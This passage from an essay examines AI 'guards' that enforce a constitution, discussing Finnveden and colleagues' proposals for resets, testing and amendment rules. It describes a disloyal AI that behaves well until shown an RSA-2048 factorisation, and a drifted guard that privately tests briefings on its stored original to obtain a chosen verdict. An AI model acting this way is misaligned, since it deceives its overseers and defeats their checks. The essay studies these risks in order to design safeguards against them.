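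Most of the safety comes from this assumption, because an aligned guard, like the AI in the earlier game that cared about people's rights, needs no restraint. It would also have a reason to want the resets and reloads, since they protect a goal it already has.

The institution must also be dominant, with military and economic power that nobody can challenge. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several such institutions with conflicting values fought, and suggested that natural selection might take over. To stay dominant, an institution would have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that it could probably run one AI per person to watch everyone all the time, though they think it would need much less. Either way, an AI guarding a constitution that guaranteed privacy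 would have strong reasons to watch people.

Finally, the argument is about AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence, and the tests depend on this. Testers who are at least as capable as the AI can find and remove any clue that it is being tested, and they can recognise a harmful plan. They could lose both abilities with an AI much more capable than themselves.

Even testers as capable as the AI can't create every situation it might face. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes, and nobody is known to have found them. A disloyal AI could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the primes. The AI could check them with one multiplication, but testers who can't find them could never stage that situation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI closely whenever it receives such an input, or using tools that reveal its intentions from its internal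 computations.

Human-level guards could not safely watch a steward far more capable than themselves. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this and say the institution might have to ban any AI better than its own. The guards would then protect people from a superintelligent steward by not letting anyone build one. But a billion human-level AIs working together would be far more capable than all humans, so the guards would in effect be a steward themselves.

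Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about stable goals than about storage or defence against outsiders. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but say they can't identify and rule out every possible source of it.

### Briefing a judge from the past

The original guard's values can't have drifted while it was in storage, but it knows nothing about what has happened since. Suppose the charter guarantees free elections, and two centuries later most people vote through a personal AI assistant that knows their opinions and fills in their ballots. Someone reloads the original guard and asks it whether these elections are still free.

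The original has never come across such assistants, so somebody has to describe them to it. In one briefing, the assistant is a tool that records its owner's choices, like a pencil. In another, it is a proxy that chooses for its owner. Both descriptions are fair, but the original might allow the tool and forbid the proxy, so whoever writes the briefing may decide the case.

The current version of the guard would most likely write the briefing, although it is the one being examined. If it had drifted, it could privately load the original version, test a thousand briefings on it, and use one that produced the verdict it wanted. Giving that briefing to five copies of the original would not help, because it would mislead them all in the same way.

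Finnveden and colleagues have a good reply, which is that for an important decision the institution would load many copies of the original and brief them differently, with the evidence and arguments in different orders. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and they could all discuss the case afterwards. If their verdicts depended on the order of the arguments, everyone would know that something was wrong. In the election case, a copy that had heard about pencils would meet one that had heard about proxies, and they could ask for the facts needed to settle the matter.

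This would expose most one-sided briefings. It works less well if the facts all come from one source. If the current guard keeps the archives and runs the cameras, fifty different briefings can all leave out the same event. Public logs of every reload and briefing would help, as long as someone other than the guard maintained them.

Another difficulty would remain even if everyone were honest. Learning more about the present helps the original judge better, but may also shift its values. If a well-informed copy disagrees with a poorly informed one, its values may have shifted, or it may understand the case better. Finnveden and colleagues would see a warning sign if the less-informed copy, after hearing a fair summary, was confident that the other had broken a rule it never wanted broken. This test is sensible for flagrant changes, such as cancelling elections, but less useful when new information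 gives a good reason to change one's mind.

In 1791, for example, Hamilton thought the Constitution allowed Congress to charter a national bank, and Madison thought it didn't. In 1816, as president, Madison signed the charter of a second bank, having concluded that long practice had settled the question. If people could have brought back the Madison of 1791, he would presumably have objected. They would still have had to decide whether the older Madison had betrayed his principles or learned from experience.

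### Copies of one mind, and ideas it must not hear

In *Federalist 51*, Madison relied on each branch's own ambitions to make it resist the others. The AI guard's copies all have the same goal by design, so they lack such ambitions. This makes them harder to bribe and less likely to fight each other. But if the goal is wrong, none of them has a reason to object, and an argument that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest.

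People could instead appoint several guards from different developers, trained by different methods. Their mistakes would be more independent, so their combined vote would be more reliable. But each guard would have to be aligned separately, and small differences in how they understood the constitution could grow into conflicts between armed institutions. Finnveden and colleagues expect an institution with complicated goals to prefer one central interpretation that all its AIs try to follow. They suggest having several interpreters produce it and settle their disagreements before anyone acts on it.

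If some argument or fact reliably unsettled the guard, the institution could train simple AI systems to recognise it and filter it out before the guard saw it. When a decision seemed to require the filtered material, the institution could choose an option that was not ideal but clearly not disastrous. A very cautious institution could go further and halt philosophy, or even all technological progress, to prevent new kinds of cases from arising.

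This would probably work, but it would have serious drawbacks. A guard from an earlier century might have found the argument against slavery deeply unsettling. If it also had to stop such ideas from spreading, it would have to restrict what people said in order to protect a written right to free speech. Finnveden and colleagues don't recommend this, and hope that few institutions would refuse to do philosophy. They include it because an unscrupulous ruler might accept the drawbacks.

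### A charter that people can amend

A charter that nobody can change preserves its authors' mistakes. The framers of the US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any earlier amendment on the subject. If they had set no end date and had appointed an incorruptible guard, the guard might still be enforcing the clause.

If people can change a charter, the wrong people may gain control of it. Suppose a council of 100 members can amend its charter with 75 votes. Seventy-five members vote to lower the requirement to 60. Later, 60 members lower it to 51, and 51 then give the chairman sole power to amend the charter. The other 49 members oppose this last step, though 26 votes against it would have been enough to block it under the original rule.

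Drafters can declare some rights unamendable, as Germany's constitution does for human dignity. But if the ban on amendment is an ordinary clause, a majority can repeal the ban first and the right afterwards. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) discusses this theory of "double amendment". Drafters can try to prevent it by protecting the ban as well, as in Suber's example "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended" (*Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*). If an AI guard enforces that sentence perfectly, any mistake in rule R is permanent.

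### An amendment clause that amends itself

The Danish jurist Alf Ross doubted that an amendment clause could lawfully change itself at all. With the council's numbers, the puzzle that Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out looks like this:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if at least 75 members approve it.
2. Seventy-five members approve a new clause, which says that an amendment is valid if and only if at least 60 members approve it.
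3. The new clause is therefore valid, so an amendment is valid if and only if at least 60 members approve it.

The conclusion depends on line 1 but contradicts it. A later amendment with 65 votes would be valid under line 3 and invalid under line 1.

This contradiction has not troubled courts. According to Suber, 47 American states have amended the amendment clauses in their own constitutions, and no court has ever struck down such a change. But it would be a serious problem for a guard that had to prove each action lawful. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the guard could prove that any action was lawful.

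The usual reply is to date the clauses. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, describes a version by the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, in which the old clause belongs to the constitution before the change and the new clause belongs to the constitution after it. Ratti objects that this assumes the new clause replaces the old, which is true only if the new clause says so or the legal system has a rule that later laws prevail. Programmers could easily give the guard such a rule, so the contradiction need not paralyse it.

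But the rule they added would then stand above the constitution. Ross's own solution was a rule of this kind. He thought every legal system contains an unwritten, unchangeable instruction to obey the existing authority "until this authority itself points out a successor", then the successor, and so on for ever. In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Suber calls this "comical and unscientific", because no lawmaker ever enacted the instruction and logicians' need for it doesn't make it law. In an AI guard, however, the instruction would actually be written, as code. The guard would obey the council while it needed 75 votes, then 60, then 51, and finally the chairman alone.

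H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher who wrote about the rule on vehicles, distinguished two kinds of power that drafters could choose between. A "self-embracing" power can permanently limit or abolish itself. A "continuing" power can change anything except its own future extent, so each generation has as much of it as the last. If the council's power were continuing, the council could not hand everything to the chairman, because later councils would be unable to take it back. A continuing power seems better for a charter, but the council could still suspend the right not to be killed, and restoring that right a year later would not reverse any killings in the meantime.

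Hart also explained why real constitutions survive Ross's puzzle. As Suber presents his account, a constitution's authority ultimately rests on whether the country's people and officials accept it, so it can change in ways that no clause permits. For example, the first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, required every state to agree to any amendment. The framers of the present Constitution provided that it would take effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had approved it, so a guard enforcing the Articles would have had to stop them.

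Perhaps the best compromise is to fix a process and leave its results open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill also prefers a deliberative process that allows experiments, with the US Constitutional Convention as his model. He thinks a coalition of democracies would be a safer base than one country, because any one democracy might become authoritarian, but they probably wouldn't all do so. Still, an AI guard would have to judge whether a vote was free, and if it could persuade voters, it could influence the result without breaking a rule.

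The period for experiments could also end before anyone noticed. MacAskill describes leaders whose power is secure for only ten years, but who use that time to secure another twenty years, and then use those to secure another forty. They don't need the technology for permanent control at the start. Early choices about AI may matter for the same reason. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that how companies design AI's character now could set precedents for superintelligence, and agreed that only a few people have primary responsibility for that work.

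### The enforcer inside the system

The AI guard is itself an enforcer, so the constitution still depends on one. The guard has the soldiers, the police and the final say on what the constitution means. Unlike earlier enforcers, it would be something people build to want what the constitution requires.

MacAskill's design stops Hobbes's endless series of judges at the stored original. This is a better stopping point than most because, while a sovereign can repeal a law that no longer suits him, the original is a file that later versions of the guard can't change by argument.

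However, the original can judge the current police AIs only if they load it, and its verdict has an effect only if enough of them obey. If a tenth of them have drifted, the other nine-tenths can replace them once the original confirms the problem. If nine-tenths have drifted in the same direction, perhaps because they all learned the same thing, the original is as powerless as a human tribunal. Frequent resets and early testing make the first situation much more likely than the second, so a well-aligned guard could keep correcting itself long after humans had lost the power to correct it.

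None of this helps if the original AI was wrong. Suppose its training left it believing that any signed agreement counts as consent. It would approve of Ben's lifelong confinement, and every reset would restore the belief. If some later versions realized that Ben had never freely agreed, the original would probably conclude that they had drifted, and the other AIs would replace them.
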